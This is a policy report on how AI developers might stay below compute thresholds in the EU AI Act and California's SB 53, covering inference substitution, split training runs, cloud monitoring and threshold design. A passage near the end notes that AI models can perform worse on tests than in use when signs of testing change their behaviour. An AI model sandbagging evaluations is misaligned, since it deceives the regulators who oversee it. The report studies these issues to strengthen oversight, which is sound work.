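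A model can often do better with more inference compute, which lets it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1 million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

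For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations to generate a token. If its developer used 1,000 times as much compute for inference, the model might perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU threshold. Its own training compute would still be well below the threshold.

Some of the supporting data come from repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and the developer keeps the best. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times more training compute. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times more inference compute helped as much as over 100 times more training compute. Repeated sampling works best where someone can easily recognise a correct answer, for instance by running the code. Checking each attempt at a task such as designing a pathogen could take weeks in a laboratory, so repeated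 sampling may save much less training compute there.

The extra inference also requires a lot of computing at scale. By the same estimates, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses about 10^12 operations per token, while the smaller model with 1,000 times its normal inference compute uses 10^14. After about a trillion tokens, the extra inference would have used as much computing as the developer saved on training. A service that gave 100 million users 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in one day. A developer with a mass-market product therefore has little reason to avoid a threshold this way, though a group that needs answers to a few difficult questions might need little extra computing.

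The four techniques can be combined, but multiplying the estimates would be a mistake because a distilled model may gain less from expansion or repeated sampling than an ordinary one. Pistillo and Villalobos don't estimate a combined effect.

### Inference and the heavier tier

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares how the AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and a non-binding UK code treat inference. All three set their thresholds by training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. The paper doesn't cover California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but these also classify models by training and later modification, so using more inference compute wouldn't move a model into the heavier tier there either.

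Once a model is in the EU's systemic-risk tier, its provider must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including risks from how people use it after release. But the provider of a model below the threshold can multiply the model's inference compute a thousandfold without triggering the presumption of systemic risk.

Whether inference compute counts also depends on its purpose. If a model uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data for another model, the second model's developer must include that compute in the second model's total, but the same amount used to answer customers doesn't count towards any model's total.

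Ansari argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, and gives the example of a model that needs 10^24 FLOP of training instead of 10^26 because it uses more inference. The example follows Pistillo and Villalobos's argument, so it isn't independent evidence for the size of this reduction in training compute.

### Whether AI developers have bunched below the thresholds

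Pistillo and Villalobos explain how a developer could stay below a threshold, but they don't identify any that has deliberately done so. It is still not known whether developers' training runs have clustered just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

At the end of 2024, around 20 known models were above 10^25 FLOP and none was above 10^26, according to counts from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The largest training runs may not have reached 10^26 yet, so the absence of models above that level isn't clear evidence of bunching. The EU's duties also didn't begin until August 2025. These figures are therefore more useful as a picture of the industry before the rules than as evidence of a response to them.

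With so few models, even strong bunching would be hard to detect. Suppose that without a threshold, developers would produce 20 models for each tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About two of them would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Five models in that range would be more than double the expected number, but chance alone would produce five or more about one time in twenty.

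Measurements of training compute are also poor. Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or compute. Outsiders have to estimate the compute used by the others, and an error of 30% is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

The Commission has better access but may be missing the most useful figures, those for models just below the reporting threshold. Developers must automatically report a model's compute, to two significant figures, only when it reaches 10^25 FLOP. Officials can ask the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model for its technical documentation, which covers the computing resources used. Many open-source models are exempt from that requirement, so the records would still be incomplete.

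If a cluster did appear, researchers would have to separate gaming from ordinary efficiency. A developer that finds a better training method saves money whether or not there is a threshold. DeepSeek, for example, had to economise because of the US chip controls. Such efficiency gains should reduce compute for models of many sizes, whereas gaming should mostly affect models that would otherwise have slightly exceeded the threshold.

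Some of a developer's decisions would be better evidence of gaming than its compute totals. It might publish a large synthetic dataset shortly before its final estimate was due, or stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and spend the savings on inference. Internal documents could show whether the threshold was the reason. The most convincing statistical evidence would come from a change in the threshold, as it did for Japanese cars.

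## Splitting one training run into several

A developer might try to stay below a compute threshold by splitting one training run into several smaller ones. Bank customers have long split cash deposits to avoid attention in the same way, which is a crime under American law, known as structuring.

### The $10,000 cash report

US financial institutions must report cash transactions above $10,000. According to FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, they must also report smaller transactions by or for one person that add up to more than $10,000 in a single day. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report.

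The counting rule doesn't require the bank to add the two deposits together if the second comes a day later. But FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* explains that deposits on different days can still be structuring, which is a separate criminal offence.

That offence came long after the reporting duty. Egan and Heim write in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that regulators didn't enforce the duty from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive, since they had had little reason to split deposits when few institutions were reporting them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, several appeals courts didn't consider structuring a crime, which made prosecutions difficult, so Congress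 banned it in October 1986.

### What prosecutors must prove

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who structures a transaction with "one or more" financial institutions "for the purpose of evading" the report. It therefore applies to deposits split among several banks, even though no single bank could have added them up. Attempting to structure a transaction, or helping someone else do it, is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

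Splitting a cash deposit to prevent a report is an offence, known as structuring, even if the money is legal. In one of FinCEN's examples, a man has $15,000 in cash from selling his truck. The offence depends on the depositor's purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $8,000 every evening because that is what the shop took does not commit it.

For a few months in 1994, prosecutors had to prove that a defendant accused of structuring had known it was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court imposed this requirement in *Ratzlaf v. United States*, calling structuring "not inevitably nefarious". Prosecutors had to drop many cases because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence of that knowledge. Congress removed the requirement that September, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report.

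The cash threshold has been $10,000 since 1970, when that sum was worth nearly $80,000 in today's money, so inflation has made the rule stricter without any change in the law. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* (2026) reported in July that the old figure still applied. By September the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

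### Splitting in time and splitting in space

A developer can split a training run in time, by training one model in stages, or in space, by spreading the work over several sites or cloud providers.

Developers do both for ordinary reasons. They usually train a model in stages. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, were trained in more than one data centre. The largest runs at the time needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and it is hard to get that much electricity in one place. An investigator can therefore infer very little about a developer's motives from its use of several sites.

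Kryś and colleagues call dividing a run to avoid oversight "compute structuring". They also distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates all the sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes computers and nobody is in charge. A distributed run still has a developer that owes the legal duties, but a fully decentralised one might have no obvious person to hold responsible. No project was fully decentralised when they wrote.

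*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models large training runs spread over many small sites. It finds that such runs are possible but that their cost rises steeply with scale, although the model extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

### Why splitting doesn't lower the legal total

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large first training run. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by others on the provider's behalf, counts as development of the same model, even if the provider releases the model between stages.

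Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each stage is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total reaches it halfway through the third. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes systemic risk just as if the developer had trained it in one run. A developer that had planned all three stages would have to notify the Commission well before crossing the threshold.

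Training in stages doesn't lower the total under California's SB 53 either, since it also adds later training to the original run.

Splitting a run across locations doesn't help either, because both laws count operations wherever the computers are. If the developer in the European example used a different cloud provider for each stage, the total would still be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Splitting can only hide that total from officials, and a developer that doesn't disclose it is committing evasion rather than avoidance.

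If three separate companies split the training but work for one client, the guidelines treat the result as that client's model. If the companies are independent, each later one adds more than a third of the compute already used, so it would normally become a provider itself. The third company's total should also be 1.2 × 10^25, because it includes the compute used to train the earlier models it built on.

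### Rules that look at something smaller than the model

Splitting is more useful against rules that apply to a cloud customer, a cluster of chips or a company. The main American examples come from Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025.

| Rule applies to | Example | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| The model | EU AI Act; SB 53 | None, because every stage and site counts |
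| Each cloud customer | Reports on foreign customers' large training runs, under the 2023 order | Each cloud provider sees only part of the work |
| Each cluster | Reports on very fast clusters, under the same order | Several smaller clusters can all fall below the threshold |
| Each company | $500 million revenue test in California and New York | Smaller companies can each fall below it, unless they are affiliates |

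If a customer splits a training run across three cloud providers and stays below the reporting threshold at each, no provider has breached its duty by not reporting. The customer has broken the law only if another rule covers the whole run, such as a duty on the developer or an offence like structuring.

The order's reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, was too high to reveal every large training run, even if developers didn't split them. A cluster just below that speed, working at 40% of its peak, could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The order separately required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but officials couldn't have relied on the cluster reports to find a run that a developer had concealed.

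In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expect the size of new models to discourage splitting. If a threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to divide the run among more than ten cloud providers to stay under it. Few companies can supply computing on that scale, and using that many unnoticed would be difficult.

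This argument is good for models far above a threshold but much weaker for those near it. The model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would need to be split into only two pieces to keep each below 10^25. Splitting would therefore be easiest for developers near the threshold, who also have the strongest reason to stay below it.

### Whether developers have done it

Neither Rahman nor Kryś and colleagues name a developer that has split a training run to escape a rule. Kryś and colleagues say they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try.

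Rahman considers the extra cost unattractive at present but thinks developers might accept it if regulation became a serious obstacle. This is consistent with the history of cash reporting, where evasion grew once banks started to comply. The lack of known cases is again only weak evidence that developers aren't splitting runs, since successful concealment would leave no public case.

### What a cloud provider can see

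Cloud providers charge for chips by the hour, so they already have records of how much computing each customer could have done. Someone who rents 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or about 10^25 at 40% of peak speed. Heim and colleagues think customers would find it highly difficult or impossible to falsify billing records.

These records give an upper limit, but they don't show what the customer did. The same chips could have trained one large model or a dozen small ones, or answered questions from users. Power use and the traffic between chips can help distinguish these uses. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, mostly in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even if it were as accurate there, a 5% error rate could be too high for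 automatic reports to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their workloads, then investigating when the measurements don't match what they declared.

A provider should also look at how fast a customer uses compute. A customer that uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days would reach the 10^25 threshold in 75 days at the same rate. If it leaves after 30 days, its total is below the threshold, but the provider still has a reason to ask where the training went next.

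Egan and Heim propose a scheme for cloud providers modelled on banks' customer checks. A provider would verify the identity of any customer near the threshold, along with its directors and real owners, and ask what the computing was for. Warnings could go out at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

Identity checks have to establish who really owns a customer, because a developer could rent computing through shell companies, which have also caused trouble for bank regulators. Egan and Heim suggest that officials make their own spot checks, which would be manageable while so few firms buy computing on this scale.

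### Comparing records between providers

A company can fairly easily spot a training run that uses several of its own data centres. If the run uses data centres owned by competing companies, each company sees only its share, and Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be hard unless the companies exchange information. A bank likewise sees only the deposits made with it, which is one reason the structuring offence covers deposits at several institutions.

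Exchanging customer records could break competition law, because rivals might use the information to divide up the market or copy each other's prices. Egan and Heim reply that US competition authorities have already said that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threats is unlikely to be a problem. They recommend official guidance for computing, or a law that explicitly allows the exchange. Companies could reveal less by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries on both their lists without showing each other the rest.

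That method works only if both lists identify the same customer, so it depends on good identity checks. A match also proves little by itself, because many firms rent from several suppliers to get better prices or guard against breakdowns. Someone would still have to show that the work was all for one model.

Many leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the company that owns them. Both sides then profit from fast progress, and no independent supplier checks the figures. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers in these cases.

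### Following the chips, the money and the staff

Regulators can also compare the compute a developer declares with the hardware it has. If a company reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP but its chips have run long enough to perform five times as much, it should be able to explain what else it used them for. Experiments and running models for customers may account for the difference, so a mismatch justifies questions but not an immediate penalty.

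A register of chips would help officials make this comparison across all of a developer's sites. Spreading a run out makes it less efficient, so it needs more chips, and some are more likely to appear in the register. Officials could also check spending records, since large runs need hardware worth millions or billions of dollars. Rahman proposes auditing organisations suspected of hiding such purchases, much as investigators look for structured payments.

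Rahman's study rates six countermeasures against private developers and against states. The ratings are untested judgements, because most of the measures don't exist yet.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
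| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

One proposed international agreement would require the registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, a threshold thousands of times lower than the one in the American order. This would reveal far more sites, but many of their owners would have no interest in training a leading model. Rahman doubts that even this threshold would be enough if the register counted only speed. Adding a limit on memory would raise the cost of an unregistered 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half, according to the same study.

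A hidden project spread over many sites is particularly vulnerable to whistleblowers, because it needs more people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Relying on whistleblowers also requires no new chips or software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. A similar reward could be life-changing for a technician, even though the sum would be small for the developer. It would do much less to expose a secret programme run by a foreign government, which can threaten its staff and ignore American penalties.

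### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers trust their suppliers with trade secrets and personal data, and some suppliers build systems that prevent their own staff from seeing this information. Customers would strongly resist a rule that required access to their code or training data. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme needs only identities and billing information, which suppliers already hold. This is a good answer for counting compute, but proving that two workloads trained the same model may require more information. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove particular facts about a workload without revealing anything else, but developers haven't fully tested these techniques in commercial use.

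Cloud companies' usage records can reveal a lot even if nobody reads the customer's data. For example, competitors would want to know when a company started a huge training run. Governments might also misuse access to foreign customers' records. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report to the customer's own government instead of the US government.

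Identity checks would add very little to the cost of large compute purchases. A compute scheme would concern a few buyers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars each, and large orders already involve negotiations with a sales team. Banks' compliance costs are a poor guide because banks have to watch enormous numbers of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

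The comparison becomes less favourable if the threshold never moves. As computing gets cheaper, more universities and small companies will reach it, and smaller cloud providers will have to pay for checks that Amazon or Microsoft can easily afford. Strict rules in one country could also send customers to another, including those that regulators most want to watch. Heim and colleagues therefore favour international standards like those against money laundering, but acknowledge that some governments might prefer to attract the business.

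### Which of these duties exist

The AI Act and SB 53 place their compute-based duties on developers, not on the companies that rent them chips. In early 2024, under the 2023 order, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very large models. The order and its requirement to report large clusters ended a year later. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with compute structuring.

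Chip registers were still a proposal when Rahman wrote in 2026, but the US Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers who report violations of the chip export controls. The bill wouldn't cover someone who reported a hidden training run on legally purchased chips, so Rahman recommends a parallel programme for such reports.

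## Designing thresholds that are harder to game

Counting the compute used at every stage and site of a training run stops a developer from lowering its total by splitting the work, but the developer still has the same reason to stay under the threshold. Legislators can weaken that reason by making obligations increase less sharply at the threshold. They can also use several measures, give officials discretion, regulate the company instead of the product, or test capability directly. Regulators have tried all of these somewhere, and each has a drawback, usually that the rules become less predictable or take more staff time to apply.

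### Slopes and smaller steps

The earlier model of bunching had a = $100 million and a notch at the threshold T, where duties costing $20 million began all at once. Developers that would otherwise have chosen a level between T and about 2T stopped at T.

Suppose instead that the duties cost nothing at T, that the cost rises by $10 million for each further T of compute, and that it stays at $20 million above 3T. On the rising part, a developer that would have preferred c* now trains with

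c = c* / (1 + 0.1c*/T)

If this gives less than T, the developer stops at T.

| Preferred compute | Choice with a notch | Choice with a slope | Cost of duties with a slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1T | T | T | None |
| 1.5T | T | 1.3T | $3 million |
| 2T | T | 1.7T | $7 million |
| 3T | 3T | 2.3T | $13 million |
| 10T | 10T | 10T | $20 million |

The cluster at T almost disappears, and developers that used to avoid the duties now take on some of them. But the developer that preferred 3T now cuts its compute by almost a quarter, whereas under a notch it would have crossed the threshold and trained as planned. A slope therefore distorts the choices of more developers, though it distorts each choice less.

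A slope also makes the accuracy of every estimate matter. Under a notch, a developer at 2T gains nothing by reporting 1.6T, because both figures are above the threshold. On this slope, the developer would save $4 million, and the difference is within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts.

Safety duties are also hard to divide, because a company can't file part of an incident report. In practice, legislators can only use several smaller steps. If they divided the $20 million into four steps of $5 million, at T, 2T, 4T and 8T, only developers that would otherwise choose up to about 40% more than a threshold would stop at it. There would be four small clusters instead of one large one. In Japan, cars bunched at the new weight thresholds after the government replaced its steps with more and narrower ones, which supports this prediction.

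The least burdensome duties could apply from the lowest thresholds. The EU, for example, could require a short notification at 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk duties. Few developers would limit a model's capability just to avoid this notification, and officials would get compute figures for models just below 10^25 FLOP, which they don't receive automatically now.

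### Several measures at once

Using several measures stops a maker from escaping the heavier tier by adjusting just one, provided that exceeding any of them is enough to put a product there. If a product has to exceed all of them, the maker needs to reduce only the easiest one, as Nvidia did with the A800's transfer rate. The 2023 US executive order on AI had this weakness. As Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a cluster had to be reported only if it exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and a network speed of 100 gigabits a second, so even a faster cluster was exempt if its links were slower than that.

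A rule that applies when a product exceeds any one of several measures is harder to avoid but catches more harmless products. Adding a weight limit to the definition of a pedelec would exclude some moped-like machines, but depending on the limit it could also exclude a slow cargo bike.

Each new measure also gives makers another number to design to. The US government made a performance density of 3.2 a cutoff for chips, and Nvidia's L20 then came out at 3.13. The policy writer Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that the executive order required developers to report models based on DNA or RNA above 10^23 FLOP, but general-purpose models only above 10^26. A biology developer whose model counted as general-purpose could therefore use a thousand times as much compute before having to report it.

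Heim and Koessler see capability tests and user numbers as useful additions to a training-compute threshold. The tests would help catch the most capable models, and user numbers would help catch the most widely used ones. Neither is available early enough for a first filter, so both are more useful for correcting the first classification later.

### Designation and rebuttal

A developer has less reason to design to a threshold if officials can override it. The AI Act lets the Commission put a model below the threshold in the stricter tier, or keep one above it out of that tier.

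The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to *Art 51*. The panel has 60 independent experts. *Article 90* allows them to alert the Commission if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The Commission says the criteria for designation include test results, the number of users and access to tools. According to its answers on AI agents, a model's autonomy can also be decisive.

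The Commission is not known to have designated any model in this way by December 2026. Its web page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions a special meeting in October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but no alert. Designation has also been a low priority. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had postponed work on the criteria for designation.

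The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, has a small safety staff, and this limits how often it could use the power. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also describes technical dialogues with providers as the Office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. A developer deciding whether to stay just below 10^25 FLOP could reasonably conclude that designation is unlikely.

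A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Orrick notes that the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better chance than one at 10^26, which makes the jump in obligations at the threshold slightly less abrupt. If the rebuttal fails, the model counts as having had systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions.

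Discretion makes regulation less predictable for companies. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP can calculate its compute in advance, but it can't know whether officials will later find the model as capable as the leading models. If they designate it, the developer must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment and must present new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Published criteria and early opinions on planned models would reduce this uncertainty, but the Commission has postponed work on the criteria, and early opinions take staff time.

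### Anti-avoidance clauses

Tax authorities have faced the same problem for much longer. Many have a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets them ignore a transaction that satisfies the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to have such a clause for company tax. It covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose and lack valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

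A similar clause for AI could cover a developer that publishes synthetic data only to exclude the compute used to generate it from its training total. Officials would count that compute anyway, unless the developer had published the data for other researchers to use. The two cases may look identical from outside, so officials would need internal documents or a suspicious sequence of events to tell them apart, much as prosecutors do when they have to prove why someone split a cash deposit.

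The United Kingdom limits the uncertainty for taxpayers. Its anti-avoidance clause, adopted in 2013, applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, which leaves ordinary tax planning alone. The tax authority must also ask for an independent panel's opinion before using the clause. These protections make the clause slower to use and leave milder avoidance untouched.

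Legislators can also write a narrower clause that prohibits one kind of gaming. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, prohibits companies from splitting their services to avoid its numerical thresholds. The AI Act has no such clause for its compute threshold. Its counting rules and the power of designation partly prevent this kind of gaming, but they don't penalise a developer for trying.

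### Regulating the company instead of the model

If duties apply to a company's whole operation, the company can't reduce them by distilling or relabelling one model. This approach suits duties that aren't tied to a single model, such as California's SB 53 requirements that large developers set up anonymous channels for whistleblowers and plan for risks from models that only their own staff use.

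California and New York have only partly adopted this approach. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that exceed both $500 million in revenue and 10^26 operations of training compute. A company with revenue of $2 billion whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore be exempt from most of the law, and it could use any of the ways of keeping training compute down to stay exempt.

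Ball argues that developers want to reduce compute even without a rule because it is a cost, while companies generally want more revenue. This argument works well for firms far above a revenue threshold, but firms near one do hold back, as the Pakistani firms did before the government raised the threshold for value added tax.

A company can stay below a revenue threshold more easily by delaying sales than by shrinking. SB 53 uses gross revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company heading for $510 million could delay more than $10 million of sales until January and spend another year in the lighter tier, though a fast-growing company would gain only that year. Moving sales to a subsidiary wouldn't help, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. Licensing the model to an unaffiliated partner might help if the partner sold access to it and kept most of the money. No AI company is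 known to have used delayed sales or licensing to stay below the threshold.

Revenue can also be a poor guide to danger. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train an extremely capable model before selling anything, and it would still have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer. A threshold based on AI development spending would cover it, but would also give companies a reason to classify that spending as something else.

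The revenue notch in SB 53 is probably small. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold, and many of the duties require publishing documents. A company would gain little by holding back growth to avoid them. But such light duties also put less pressure on a company to change how it works.

### Testing capability directly

Direct tests suit the purpose of these laws better than any proxy does. If a distilled model can help someone attack a computer network, a good test can detect that, however little compute the developer used. A test can also clear a large model that is not dangerous.

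However, testing every model would be slow and expensive, and a passing score is also a threshold. A company can design its product to pass the test without reducing the risk, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published sequence of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers and didn't need to steer. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software detected these tests from the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

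The American limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would emit 0.84 kg annually at the limit and about 34 kg at 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory measured emissions accurately, but only under conditions that the software could detect. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. They didn't need to understand the software, because comparing the road and laboratory measurements was enough to show that something was wrong.

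The EU began adding on-road tests to its approval process in 2017. A car's software can't easily distinguish these from normal driving, but traffic, weather and hills make the results less consistent. The EU therefore initially allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Making a test harder to recognise can make it less precise, and regulators have to allow for that when setting the limit.

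AI models can also perform worse on a test than in use, either because the developer trained them to or because signs of testing change their behaviour. Regulators could look for this by comparing test scores with performance on real work, and by running tests that resemble ordinary use. The Commission can demand access to a model for its evaluations, so it doesn't have to rely on the provider's results.

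Developers usually want to advertise high scores in programming or science, which offers some protection against deliberately low results on those tests. They have no such commercial reason to advertise a model's knowledge of pathogens, so tests of dangerous skills need closer checking.

### Which way to move the threshold

Even a well-chosen compute threshold goes out of date. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it. But the largest training runs are also growing, by about four times a year according to Heim and Koessler, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced.

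Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the two trends continue for three years. If better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports, the threshold must fall to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to keep catching the same level of capability. To keep pace with the largest training runs, it must rise to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 1,000 times higher.

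Legislators therefore have to decide whether to target a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models of the day. The AI Act leans towards the second, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission also says that updates should ensure the threshold still singles out those models. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous after better models appear, unless society improves its defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

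In their 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues suggested using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of capability becomes harder to track as methods improve. Ansari reports that they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. No known model was above that level at the end of 2024, so the change would have freed every model then above 10^25 from the presumption of systemic risk.

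The number of models that now exceed 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put Epoch AI's latest count above 30, up from around 20 at the end of 2024, but Tech Jack Solutions has also given a figure of 12, so this is weak evidence. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a better basis for a count.

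France and Germany wanted a higher threshold mainly to ease the burden on their own companies. In January 2025, the French government asked for the threshold to be updated before the duties began that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, both governments were pushing for an increase (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the classification.

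The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without the full legislative procedure. It planned to brief member states in September 2025, but by April 2026 it hadn't committed to an update. It is not known to have changed the threshold since.

Waiting lets developers plan around a stable threshold and avoids releasing models from duties just before enforcement begins. But the list of covered models grows while the Office has few people to examine them. Under the recitals, which explain the Act's aims, benchmarks and other indicators of capability should also supplement the compute threshold, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

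An automatic formula would remove the delay. For example, legislators could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. But a developer would then have to guess its competitors' compute use to know which tier its own model would be in. A fixed timetable for reviews is a compromise. From 2027, California's technology department must report every year on whether the state should update its thresholds for models and companies.

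### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Some critics think adjusting compute thresholds won't fix them. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Ball, writing about a year after GPT-4 came out, argued that developers already look for ways to use less compute because it is expensive, and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

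Ball concludes that regulators have two bad options. If they raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, it will cover only the biggest companies, which he believes already take safety seriously, and smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities without oversight. If they leave it unchanged, cheaper computing will eventually bring much of the industry under rules written for a few leaders. He would keep reporting requirements for the largest runs but otherwise rely on existing law, voluntary standards and better guidance on testing.

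Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks that thresholds are meant as a first filter before closer evaluation. They still accept some precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided regulators can remove any that turn out unnecessary.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defends the same two-stage system. It argues that without a first filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, including thousands that could be expected to pose no such risk. Many startups couldn't afford the tests, though large companies could.

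The claim that a compute threshold spares small developers is well supported. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on an Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $14 million for the final run alone. A university group or a new company won't reach 10^25 FLOP by accident. The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to review the threshold but not to abandon it.

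The critics are right that the link between training compute and capability is unstable, and a study Heim later co-wrote partly supports them. In 2024, he and Koessler recommended counting only the first large training run. A year later, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to updating a released model's parameters. They found that the link between initial training and capability had weakened as developers made more use of inference, synthetic data and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. They added that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

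Some of Ball's examples are weaker than they look. He mentions a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters. But compute also depends on the amount of training text. If both models were dense, one with an eighteenth of the parameters and six times as much text would still use a third of the compute. Ball also describes a Japanese company, Sakana AI, that merged existing models into a better one with very little new compute. Under the Commission's later guidelines, the total compute for such a model includes what was used to train the models that went into it.

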